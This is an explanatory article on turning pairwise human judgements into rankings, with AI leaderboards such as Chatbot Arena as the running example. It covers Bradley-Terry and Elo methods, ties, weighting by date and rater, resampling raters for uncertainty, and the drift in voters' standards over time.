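# Ranking by pairwise human judgements: weighting by date, strength of preference and rater reliability

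## How pairwise judgements become a ranking

In pairwise comparison, people look at two items at a time and say which is better. A statistical model then turns many of these judgements into a single ranking. Psychologists have used the method since the 1920s, and chess federations rate players from game results with a closely related calculation. In recent years, pairwise comparison has also become a common way to rank AI systems that write text. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a question, reads answers from two AI models and votes for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 240,000 votes after several months of operation, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total above 3 million a year later.

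In each pairwise judgement, a rater says which of two items is better, or that they tie. The items can be answers, images, essays or whole AI models. An analyst uses all the judgements together to estimate a score for each item, then ranks the items by score.

The basic calculation uses only which item won each comparison. It treats old and new judgements alike, even if an item has since changed. Many raters also say how strongly they preferred the winner, but "slightly better" and "far better" both count as one win. A careless rater has as much influence as a careful one. Analysts can modify the basic calculation to account for all three factors.

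### Comparing and scoring

A score from 0 to 100 carries far more detail than a choice between two items, and scores can be converted into comparisons afterwards, so asking raters for scores seems better. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this reasoning in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They randomly assigned the 100 participants in each task either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two, then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. Two of the tasks, on taglines and search results, have no correct answer, so there they counted disagreements between participants instead.

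| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
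| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in every task, though for taglines the difference is only two points. People do not seem to compare two things by privately scoring each and subtracting. Part of the time saved probably comes from giving fewer answers, because participants who compared gave one answer per pair of questions.

The main problem with scores is calibration. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that even after careful training, a scale can vary substantially between participants, and within one participant from day to day. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgement, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. An item's average therefore depends partly on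 which raters scored it. When a rater compares two items instead, the rater's general harshness cancels out because it affects both items equally.

Comparison modestly improved agreement in that study. Each rater's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.777 to 0.923 when raters compared, against 0.714 to 0.870 when they scored. Higher figures from other studies can make the method look better than it is. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports 95% agreement between raters, and attributes it partly to pairs in which one caption was obviously better.

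Comparing items is not always better than rating them. Shah and colleagues found that under either method, the expected squared error per item shrinks in proportion to the number of measurements and grows with the noise in each one. A comparison yields only one bit, so its noise has to be low enough to make up for that. They advise running a small pilot on questions with known answers to measure the noise in both formats. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) argue for using cheap thumbs-up ratings first to find roughly where each item stands, then comparisons to separate the close contenders. They also point out that comparisons contain no information about the average quality of the items, and no later adjustment can supply it, so ten poor answers yield as clear a ranking as ten good ones.

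### Win rates and unequal opponents

The simplest summary of a set of judgements is each item's win rate. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, compares models by their win rate against one fixed competitor, with each tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

A shared opponent makes the rates comparable, but Kargi and Salinas (2026) note in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* that the ranking can change when the opponent changes. They also note that a very strong or very weak opponent produces nearly one-sided results, which barely separate the candidates.

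Win rates can put items in the wrong order when the items have no shared opponent. Suppose item X is compared only with a weak item, W, and wins 75 of 100 judgements, while item Y is compared only with a strong item, S, and wins 50 of 100. X has the higher win rate. But if S has won 90 of 100 judgements against W, Y is very likely better than X, because Y is as good as S and S beats W more often than X does. Reaching this conclusion requires combining the judgements that link Y to X through S and W, since no single item's record includes them all.

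### The Bradley-Terry model

To follow such chains an analyst needs a rule that connects scores with the chance of winning. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. As Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry later formalised it. If item i has score s_i and item j has score s_j, then

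P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same number to every score changes none of them. The analyst therefore has to fix a reference point, for instance by setting the average score to zero.

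The Bradley-Terry model's main assumption is that quality lies along one line, so that A's advantage over C follows from A's advantage over B and B's over C. This reduces how many numbers must be estimated. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform on which researchers compare AI answers to questions about scientific literature, with 47 AI models and 20,832 judgements. The models form 1,081 pairs, so estimating a separate winning chance for each pair would leave about 19 judgements per pair, even if every pair were judged equally often. The Bradley-Terry model needs only 46 free numbers. But if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their judgements.

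The usual way to find the scores is maximum likelihood: choose the scores under which the observed judgements would have been most probable. Multiplying the probabilities of all judgements gives the likelihood. Its logarithm is easier to handle, because products become sums:

ln L = sum over all judgements n of ln P(winner n beats loser n)

This function has no false peaks, so any climb that keeps going up ends at the best fit. The slope shows what the fit does. Changing s_i changes ln L at the rate

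slope for item i = sum over the judgements of item i of (y − P(i beats its opponent))

where y is 1 if i won and 0 if it lost. At the peak the slope is zero, which means that item i's actual number of wins equals the number that the model predicts against the opponents it met. A win over a weak item was likely anyway and adds little. A win over a strong one adds a lot.

Zermelo's method for reaching the peak is still in use. It starts with every strength, π_i = exp(s_i), at 1. It then replaces each item's strength with the item's number of wins divided by the sum of 1/(π_i + π_j) over its judgements, and repeats this until the strengths settle. Han and colleagues note that the method always converges when the best fit exists, but often slowly.

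### The Elo scale

Leaderboards usually convert raw Bradley-Terry scores to the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess in the late 1950s, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The conversion multiplies each raw score by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%.

On this scale X is 191 points above W, S is 382 above W, and Y is level with S. Y therefore leads X by 191 points and should win about 75% of judgements between them, although no rater compared the two.

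The choice of scale factor changes the size of the gaps between items but not their order, so it is worth checking the factor before comparing numbers from different places. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, note that world football's governing body, FIFA, uses 600 where chess uses 400. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, write that Chatbot Arena multiplies its coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000. Taken literally, this would mean that a 400-point gap in the model they define corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

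### Ten judgements of two items

In this invented example of the arithmetic, three raters, R1, R2 and R3, compare item A with item B ten times. "Old" means 12 months ago and "new" means now. A strength of 1 means a slight preference, 2 a clear one and 3 a strong one.

| Judgement | Winner | Age | Strength | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | old | 1 | R1 |
| 2 | A | old | 1 | R1 |
| 3 | A | old | 3 | R2 |
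| 4 | A | old | 1 | R2 |
| 5 | A | new | 1 | R1 |
| 6 | A | new | 3 | R3 |
| 7 | B | old | 2 | R2 |
| 8 | B | new | 1 | R1 |
| 9 | B | new | 1 | R2 |
| 10 | B | new | 2 | R3 |

With only two items the maximum-likelihood fit has a closed form. The model has to predict six wins for A in ten, so the odds are 6 to 4 and the gap is

400 log10(wins of A / wins of B) = 400 log10(6/4) = 70 points in favour of A

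The standard error is 173.7 × √(1/6 + 1/4), or about 112 points. A 95% interval runs from A being about 149 points behind to 290 ahead, or from a 30% to an 84% chance of winning. Ten judgements are too few to tell which item is better. At the same 60% share, it would take about 100 independent judgements for the lead to reach twice its standard error. The plain fit also does not show that A's support fell from four of the five old judgements to two of the five new ones.

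On the same data, the choice of algorithm can affect how fast the estimates converge and whether they converge at all. Zermelo's method starts from a strength ratio of 1 and, updating A before B, reaches 1.36 after one pass and 1.47 after two, approaching 1.5. Mark Newman's variant, which Han and colleagues analyse, sets A's strength to 6/4 times B's and reaches 1.5 in one step, provided the program updates one item at a time. If it updates both at once from the old values, the ratio alternates between 2.25 and 1. Han and colleagues prove that simultaneous updating can fail to converge in this way.

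### Ties

The ten judgements contain no ties, but real data usually do. SciArena's 20,832 judgements include 1,746 ties and another 587 of "both bad". The usual treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side, so y equals 0.5 in the likelihood. Kargi and Salinas point out that this is the same as entering the tie as two rows, one with each item as winner, each counting half. An eleventh judgement that tied would change the count from 6–4 to 6.5–4.5 and shrink A's lead from 70 points to 64.

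Zhao and colleagues get the same result by entering every judgement twice and splitting each tie between the two sides. The scores are correct, but a textbook standard error computed from the doubled table would be too small by a factor of about 1.4, because it would count each judgement as two. They estimate uncertainty by resampling, which avoids this problem if the program resamples the original judgements before doubling them.

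The half-win rule is convenient, but it implies an odd assumption about how often ties occur. Szczecinski and Djebbi derived a probability model that would justify the rule. In that model the chance of a tie is 2 × P(i beats j) × P(j beats i), where both terms are ordinary Bradley-Terry chances. For equal items this is 50%, far above SciArena's overall tie rate of 11%, even with "both bad" included. This does little harm to the order of the items, but it means the fitted chances are not reliable forecasts of how often raters will declare a tie. Szczecinski and Djebbi propose a version with an adjustable tie rate, and models with a separate tie parameter date back to 1967 and 1970.

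### When no finite scores exist

The fit can fail to produce a single ranking of all the essays. If raters compare essays 1 to 5 only with one another, and essays 6 to 10 only with one another, the judgements don't determine the distance between the two groups, because adding the same amount to every score in one group leaves the fit equally good.

A chain of comparisons between all items is necessary, but *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses that it is not sufficient. Suppose a new item C meets A three times and wins every time. Raising C's score always makes those wins more probable, so the best score is infinite. The exact requirement, which Zermelo and later Lester Ford proved, is that however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Mathematicians call a set of comparisons with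 this property strongly connected. Without it, the fit can assign chances of exactly 0 or 1 to some outcomes, as Butler explains in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. Counting each tie as half a win for both items helps, because it provides a partial win in each direction.

Two repairs are common. Angelopoulos and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the scores, which pulls extreme scores towards zero and makes the solution unique. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adjusts the win counts so that the requirement always holds. Both give finite scores, but an unbeaten item's score depends heavily on the repair, because the data don't determine how far ahead the item is. For example, adding half a notional win to each side of C's record against A gives C a lead of 400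 log10(3.5/0.5) = 338 points, while adding a tenth of a win gives a lead of 597.

### Elo's running update

Elo's name belongs to a scale and also to a procedure, and the two are easy to confuse. The procedure never looks at all judgements together. It handles them one at a time, and after each one it changes the ratings of the two items involved:

new rating of i = old rating of i + K × (y − P(i beats j))

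The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. K is a constant, usually 16 or 32 according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). With K at 32, a win between equally rated items moves each rating by 16 points, while a win with a predicted probability of 90% moves each by about 3.

The bracket in this update also appears in the slope of the log-likelihood. The maximum-likelihood fit adds up the brackets of all judgements and adjusts the scores until the sums are zero. Elo's procedure takes one judgement at a time and moves the scores by a fixed multiple, K, of its bracket. This is stochastic gradient ascent on the Bradley-Terry likelihood with a constant step size. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) therefore interprets K as a learning rate, which an analyst can choose by testing how well different values predict held-out results.

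Each step starts where the last one ended, so the result depends on the order of the judgements. If both items start at the same rating and K is 32, taking the ten judgements above as listed, with A's six wins first, raises A's lead to 154 points but leaves A 6 points behind B at the end. Taking B's four wins first leaves A 90 points ahead. The maximum-likelihood fit puts A 70 points ahead in either order.

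Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, object to Elo updates because the resulting ratings depend on the order of the judgements. Evaluators of AI models often shuffle the judgements many times, run the updates on each shuffle and report the average, which Liu and colleagues regard as a workaround that leaves the cause in place. They instead maximise the likelihood of all the judgements at once, and their full method adds a parameter for each rater. SciArena chose the Bradley-Terry fit over Elo updates for the same reason.

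The Elo procedure is still a respectable estimator for a steady stream of results. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) proved that under the Bradley-Terry model it estimates the true ratings at a rate competitive with the best known methods. Its fixed step also lets old results fade, which suits chess players, whose skill changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this as both the benefit and the drawback of running updates, because the scores never converge. They can track changes in skill, but they keep fluctuating even when skill is constant. For a fixed set of judgements about fixed items, this fluctuation only adds error. K also controls both the noise in the ratings and the speed at which old results fade, so the two can't be set separately. An analyst who wants older judgements to count for less can explicitly give them smaller weights in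 a full fit.

### Giving judgements different weights

The weighted fit changes one thing in the log-likelihood. Each judgement gets a weight w_n, which multiplies its term:

weighted ln L = sum over all judgements n of w_n × ln P(winner n beats loser n)

With every weight at 1 this is the ordinary fit. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the scores as entering the judgement twice, and a weight of 0 removes it. A tie enters as two rows with half its weight on each. In the simplest form of all three adjustments, w_n depends on the age of the judgement, on the strength of the preference, or on the rater. An analyst who wants to use several at once can multiply the separate weights. For two items the closed form survives, with sums of weights in place of counts:

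gap = 400 log10(total weight of A's wins / total weight of B's wins)

Published rankings already use weights for other purposes. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI models by matches in ten games and weights each match by one over the number of matches in its game, so that a quick game with thousands of matches does not outweigh a slow one. LMArena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, reweights judgements to treat models with few comparisons fairly.

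Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the best-fitting scores where they were. (With a penalty term in the fit this is no longer true, because the data then count for more against the penalty.) Most software, however, computes the standard error as if the weights were counts of real judgements, and would report an error smaller by a factor of about three. The effective sample size guards against this. It is the number of equally weighted judgements that would carry as much information as the weighted set:

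effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

Ten judgements with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10, whatever the weight. If five judgements have weight 1 and five have weight 0.25, the weights sum to 6.25 and their squares sum to 5.3125, so the effective sample size is 6.25² / 5.3125 = 7.35. If A's weighted share is still 60%, the approximate standard error of the gap is 173.7 / √(effective sample size × 0.6 × 0.4), which rises from 112 to 131 points.

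Unequal weights always reduce precision in this sense, so an adjustment helps only if it removes enough error of another kind to make up for the loss. A weight of zero can do more harm, because removing the only judgement that links two groups of items leaves the distance between them undefined. The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent, and several judgements by one person often are not.

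Reward models, which are used to train AI systems, replace the table of item scores with a neural network that can score any answer, including answers no rater has compared. Developers usually train this network on the same Bradley-Terry likelihood, so they can weight the judgements here too.

### Resampling whole raters

A ranking can look far more certain than it is when judgements by the same rater are not independent. Suppose 20 raters each compare A with B 50 times. Twelve always choose A, perhaps because they like its tone, and eight always choose B. A therefore wins 600 of the 1,000 judgements, and the usual formula gives a gap of 70 points with a standard error of 11. But there are only 20 independent opinions, which give a standard error of about 79.

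The bootstrap, a general method for measuring uncertainty by resampling the data, can account for this if it resamples raters. From a list of 20 raters, the analyst draws 20 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a rater is drawn, all of their judgements are included. The analyst then recomputes any weights, refits the scores and records the gap between the two items' scores. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the recorded gaps is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them gives a 95% interval. Recomputing the weights each time matters when they are estimated from the data, as rater reliability is, because they are uncertain too. Some draws may leave an item unbeaten, so the fit needs a small penalty to keep that item's score finite.

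The method needs a fair number of raters, and the ten-judgement example has only three. R1 favoured A by 3 to 1, R2 split 2–2 and R3 split 1–1. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three raters from these three with replacement. In eight of them R1 is missing and the gap is zero; in one of them R1 appears three times and the gap is 191 points. The standard deviation over all 27 is 55 points, about half the 112 that the ordinary formula gives. Three people are too few to show how much raters differ, and two of these three happened to split evenly, so the smaller figure doesn't indicate greater precision. The larger figure is safer here, but even it assumes that the ten judgements are independent.

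Leaderboards have to turn such intervals into statements about rank. Arena (also known as Chatbot Arena or LMArena) prints a rank spread beside each model's position, showing the best and worst rank the model could have, given the confidence intervals of all models. The spread is only as reliable as those intervals. Arena now computes them with a formula instead of a bootstrap, which is much faster, but such a formula accounts for dependence among the same rater's judgements only if it first groups the errors by rater.

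Resampling cannot detect a bias that all raters share. If every rater favours longer answers, every resample will too, and the interval will narrow around the wrong score as the data grow. Kargi and Salinas make the same point about AI judges. Their bootstrap captures the noise between comparisons, but a systematic bias for or against a model remains in every resample. Detecting such a bias requires a measure of quality that does not come from the same judgements.

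## Weighting judgements by their age

An old judgement can mislead for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The item may have changed since, as when a company updates an AI model but keeps its name. Raters may have changed their standards and would now judge the same two answers differently. Or people may now ask different questions, on which the items have different strengths. Giving old judgements smaller weights suits the first problem best and is often unsuitable for the other two.

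In practice the reasons are hard to tell apart. In December 2023 Chiang and colleagues separated Chatbot Arena's votes for OpenAI's model GPT-4 by version. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, so voters should prefer the March version about 57% of the time. OpenAI had switched its service to the June version on 27 June, and Arena had then retired the March version, so the two sets of votes came from different months. Chiang and colleagues offered three explanations: the voters or their questions had changed, the March version had never faced the models that arrived after July, or voters really did prefer it. They put the March version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes its win rates had held up, which favours the third explanation. Giving older votes less weight could not have settled this, because every earlier vote on the March version dated from before the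 switch.

| What changed | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An item, at a known date | Compare its results against unchanged items before and after | Treat the versions as two items |
| An item, gradually or at unknown dates | Compare its results against unchanged items month by month | Decay, or scores that vary over time |
| Raters' standards | Follow verdicts on pairs of unchanged items | Rank by relative verdicts; adjust absolute ones with reference items |
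| Mix of questions | Compare the shares of languages and subjects over time | Rank each type separately, or weight the types to a chosen mix |
| Mix of opponents | Look for items with few or no shared opponents | Fit all judgements together and keep the items linked |

### Exponential decay

The usual rule for recency weighting is exponential decay:

w = 0.5^(age / half-life)

A judgement made today has weight 1. After one half-life it has weight 0.5, and after two it has 0.25. All weights shrink at the same rate, so the ratio between any two never changes, and it makes no difference which date counts as "today" unless the fit includes a penalty term. With a fixed cut-off, such as using only the past 12 months, a judgement drops from full weight to none from one day to the next, so the ranking can change on a day when nobody votes.

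In the ten-judgement example, the old judgements are 12 months old. With a half-life of 6 months each has weight 0.25. A's four old wins and two new ones add up to 3.00, and B's one old win and three new ones add up to 3.25. B now leads by 400 log10(3.25/3.00), or 14 points, where the plain fit put A ahead by 70. Other half-lives give other answers:

| Half-life | Weight of an old judgement | A's total | B's total | Result | Effective sample size |
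|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 1 | 6.00 | 4.00 | A leads by 70 | 10.0 |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.50 | A leads by 23 | 9.0 |
| 6 months | 0.25 | 3.00 | 3.25 | B leads by 14 | 7.4 |
| 3 months | 0.0625 | 2.25 | 3.06 | B leads by 54 | 5.6 |
| New judgements only | 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | B leads by 70 | 5.0 |

The order reverses at a half-life of about 7.6 months, so the analyst's choice of half-life determines which item ranks first. The data do little to settle the order, since at a half-life of 6 months the standard error of the gap is about 128 points, nine times the gap itself. It is also far from clear that A's support really fell over the year. Randomly shuffling the dates among the ten judgements would produce a difference between old and new at least as large as the observed one 52% of the time. The same shuffle is a sensible first test on a larger dataset.

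Decay also limits precision. If judgements arrive at a steady rate, the sum of their weights approaches the monthly number of judgements times the half-life in months, divided by ln 2, and the sum of the squared weights approaches half of that. The effective sample size therefore cannot exceed the number of judgements collected in 2 / ln 2, or about 2.9, half-lives. With a half-life of 6 months, a leaderboard that runs for ten years is no more precise than an unweighted one with 17 months of data.

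### How quickly Elo discounts old results

Elo's running update already discounts the past, and K sets the rate. To see how fast, take two items of nearly equal rating that raters compare again and again, and let D be the gap between them. For a small gap, the chance that the first item wins is about 1/2 + D/695. (The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at its midpoint, and one unit of raw score is 173.7 points, which gives 4 × 173.7 = 695.) Each comparison moves the two ratings by K(y − P) in opposite directions, so the gap changes by twice that:

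new D = D + 2K(y − 1/2 − D/695) = (1 − 2K/695) × D + 2K(y − 1/2)

The old gap contains the effect of every earlier result, and each new comparison multiplies it by (1 − 2K/695). The number of comparisons that halves an old result's influence is therefore

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − 2K/695)

With K at 32, each new comparison of an evenly matched pair multiplies the weight of that pair's earlier results by 0.908, so their weight halves after about 7 comparisons. With K at 4, the multiplier is 0.988 and halving takes about 60 comparisons. Old results fade more slowly for lopsided pairs because the expected-score curve is flatter there.

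When an item meets many different opponents whose ratings hold steady, each result influences its rating for about twice as long, because only the item's own rating moves in response. The half-lives become roughly 15 and 120 comparisons. *A Discrete Evolutionary Model for Chess Players' Ratings* (2011) reports that K in chess is typically between 10 and 30. In that range, a game against a similar opponent loses half its influence after about 16 to 48 further games.

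These half-lives are measured in comparisons, whereas decay by age is measured in months. GPT-4's June version collected 11,944 votes between late June and early December 2023, or about 73 a day. With K at 4, a vote on that model would have lost half its influence in under two days, while a vote on a rarely shown model could have kept most of its influence for months. This difference is hard to justify if both models change at the same rate, and even harder if neither changes.

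The choice of K also depends on the scale. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that when the scale factor is multiplied by some number, K must be multiplied by the same number for the algorithm to behave the same way. A K of 32 on the chess scale therefore corresponds to 48 on FIFA's. Discounting old results too fast is one risk, and failing to converge is another. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's men's ranking and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not converged. National teams play few matches, so their starting ratings probably still had a large influence.

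Discounting old judgements quickly makes the ratings noisy. With K at 32, the Elo gap between two equal items is about as precise as an estimate from 21 equally weighted judgements, even if raters supply thousands, and its typical error is 76 points. With K at 4, the gap is about as precise as an estimate from 173 judgements, and the typical error is 26 points. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves more generally that the ratings quickly settle into a spread of values, which narrows to a single point only as K approaches zero.

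In Chatbot Arena's first months, Chiang and colleagues tried to find a K that kept the ratings stable but still let new models climb quickly. They gave up and averaged the ratings over 1,000 random orders of the votes, which also removed the recency weighting, since every vote was then equally likely to come last. They later switched to a Bradley-Terry fit, reasoning that most of the models are static. They warned, though, that companies can change a hosted model without notice, and tried to pin specific versions where possible.

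### Letting scores change over time

Decay produces one current score for each item. The alternative is to give each item a separate score in each period and penalise large jumps between periods. In a dynamic Bradley-Terry model the analyst maximises

sum over judgements of ln P(winner beats loser, at the scores of that period) − sum over items and periods of (s_i(t) − s_i(t−1))² / (2v)

where v is the variance of the change that the analyst expects from one period to the next. If v is close to zero the scores can't move, and the result is the ordinary fit. If v is very large, each period gets its own separate fit.

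The ten judgements fall into two periods, old and new, so the penalty is simplest to apply to the gap between A and B. If the analyst expects this gap to change by about 174 points (one unit of raw score) in a year, A's estimated lead is 127 points a year ago and 18 now. If the analyst expects changes twice as large, the estimate puts B ahead by 28 now. The choice of v therefore matters as much as the choice of half-life, and ten judgements are too few to determine either.

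Several established systems follow this idea:

- Glicko, a successor to Elo for chess, keeps a rating deviation beside each rating. The deviation grows while a player is inactive, and a larger deviation makes the next update larger. Glicko-2 adds a volatility for each player, which is higher for players with erratic results.
- Whole-history rating fits a Bradley-Terry model to all results at once, with each player's score free to drift between games. A result in June can therefore revise the estimate for March.
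- TrueSkill Through Time does something similar with Microsoft's TrueSkill, which represents each player's skill as a normal distribution.

When all items drift at a similar rate and judgements arrive steadily, the weight these models give a result declines roughly exponentially with its age, so they offer little over plain decay. They are better when some items change and others don't, because the analyst can set v to zero for the fixed ones. They also estimate each item's score at earlier dates, which decay doesn't.

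Age weighting and a time-varying model differ most on items that raters no longer judge. Suppose item E tied with A over 20 judgements a year ago, and A has since improved by 100 points. Under age weighting, all of E's judgements have the same weight, so the weight cancels out of the equation for E's score, and the fit gives E the same score as A. E's score therefore rises by 100 points along with A's, although nobody has judged E for a year. A time-varying model compares E with A's score at the time of the judgements, so A's later improvement doesn't raise E's score.

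It is less clear whether the more elaborate systems predict votes better. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used four rating systems to predict each vote from the votes before it, with 106,000 votes on text models, 24,000 on search agents and 30,000 on models that read images. Glicko-2, TrueSkill and a running version of Bradley-Terry were about equally accurate, and Elo trailed them by a median of 3.6 percentage points. But in the paper's formulas, the running Bradley-Terry update has the same form as Elo's. Elo's lower accuracy therefore probably comes mostly from its step size, K, which sets how fast old votes fade, rather than from the lack of a model of change. If so, tuning K matters more than choosing a different system.

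### Choosing a half-life

The half-life should come from the data where possible, and the procedure of Tang and colleagues is a good template. They went through the votes in date order and always made the prediction before using the vote. For half-lives, this becomes:

1. Choose some candidates, for example 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and include no decay at all.
2. For each month, fit the scores with each candidate half-life, using only earlier judgements.
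3. Use those scores to predict the month's judgements. For each one, record −ln of the probability that the fit gave to the actual winner.
4. Average these penalties over all months and compare the candidates.

A 50% forecast has an average penalty of 0.69, and a confident wrong forecast has a much larger one. In the ten-judgement example, the old judgements give A an 80% chance. Using that forecast for the five new judgements gives an average penalty of 1.05, which is worse than forecasting 50%. Choosing a half-life with this test requires judgements from many dates. In this example, all the old judgements are the same age, so every half-life gives the same forecast.

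Candidate half-lives often differ little in performance. Resampling raters shows how large the noise is, and the longest half-life that does about as well as the best one is then a good choice because it keeps more data. Tang and colleagues used the first 5% of votes to tune how their systems predicted ties, and evaluated on the rest. Separate votes for tuning and evaluation are useful here too, because the best of several candidates will look a little better than it is on the votes used to choose it. The same procedure can help with other choices, such as how to treat ties. Tang and colleagues found that ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved accuracy by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the system.

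This test measures only how well a half-life predicts later votes. If voters come to favour longer answers, a ranking with a short half-life will reflect that preference and score well, whether or not the answers have improved.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Users often complain that an AI model has got worse. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether the people judging had changed instead. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, where voters could pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. They took 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, covering 106 models in 2,231 pairs. Both models in each pair were fixed, meaning that each model was either a dated version from its developer or had published weights. They compared each pair with itself over time, so that differences between pairs could not affect the trend.

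For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). The average share was 17.1%. In 2024 the share rose by 1.91 points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Verdicts on which model was better were steadier. The stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, and its share showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). The 95% interval for the total change over the 7.4 months of 2024 data is −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share varied more in 2023, at one point falling 9.4 points below its May level before steadying at 4 to 6 points below it from December. Those early months had few votes, on a small set of models, so the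 case for stable rankings rests on the 2024 data, which make up 92% of the votes.

Chen and colleagues tried hard to find another explanation:

- **Harder questions.** Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts left a rise of 1.63 points a month. On easy English questions it was 1.30.
- **Changes in how companies ran the models.** Among models whose answers stayed about the same length, the rise was 1.16 points.
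- **Changes to the website.** Looking only within the periods between changes to the voting page gave between 1.03 and 2.61 points, depending on how finely they divided the periods.

The rise could still have come from new, harsher voters replacing lenient ones, so Chen and colleagues tracked individual voters using identifiers that the site derived from network addresses. Among 24,508 identifiers active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. When the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68. Later arrivals also started out harsher, as the chance that a person's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Voters were not harsher right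 after seeing a strong model, so their standards seem to rise slowly with experience.

An identifier can cover several people on one network. The log omits the text of questions and answers, so the controls may have missed some change in the questions. It is also unclear from the data whether voters demanded better answers or noticed more flaws. Still, the within-voter result is hard to explain by a change in who votes.

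The correction uses the unchanged models as reference items. For each of 18 models with enough votes, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly rise in "both are bad" from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average was 0.19 points a month. A leaderboard can make the same correction if it keeps some unchanged models in circulation. Its operators may not want to remove all the drift, since a measure of how satisfied people are today should reflect what they expect today.

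These results are a reason not to discount old votes in a ranking merely because standards have risen, since the preferred answer stayed much the same and only its acceptability changed. Rising standards can still affect ratings indirectly, because many fits, including the one Chen and colleagues used to define the stronger model, count "both are bad" as half a win for each side. Suppose the stronger model keeps winning 66.7% of decisive votes while the decisive share falls from 70% to 56%. The half-win rule then shrinks its lead from 83 points to 66, although nobody's preference has changed. Leaving out the undecided votes avoids this. In the Arena data, doing so barely affected the ratings overall, which correlated at 0.999 with and without those votes.

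### When the questions change

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the main argument for distrusting old comparisons. Comparing models through shared opponents works only if the conditions of comparison stay the same, and on Chatbot Arena they changed. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and the share about mathematics and programming also grew. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, so their scores reflect the questions of an earlier period. The paper concludes that such comparisons "cease to represent present-day performance".

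The paper's evidence that this changes rankings comes from a simulation. Four invented models, A to D, compete on two kinds of task. Most of the first 1,000 comparisons use the first kind, and most of the last 1,000 use the second. Model B beats D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When D leaves halfway through, A and D rank too low and B and C too high, compared with the ranking when D stays throughout. The mechanism is sound, but the reversal between B and D is extreme, and the simulation doesn't show how often real models differ this much across tasks.

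Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat during 2024, even though the mix of questions kept changing. This is some evidence that such changes usually don't affect the overall order. But the share is an average over many pairs, so it would not show whether a model that is unusually good at Russian had gained while others lost. The overall order can therefore be stable while a few specialised models, or models that left early, have misleading scores.

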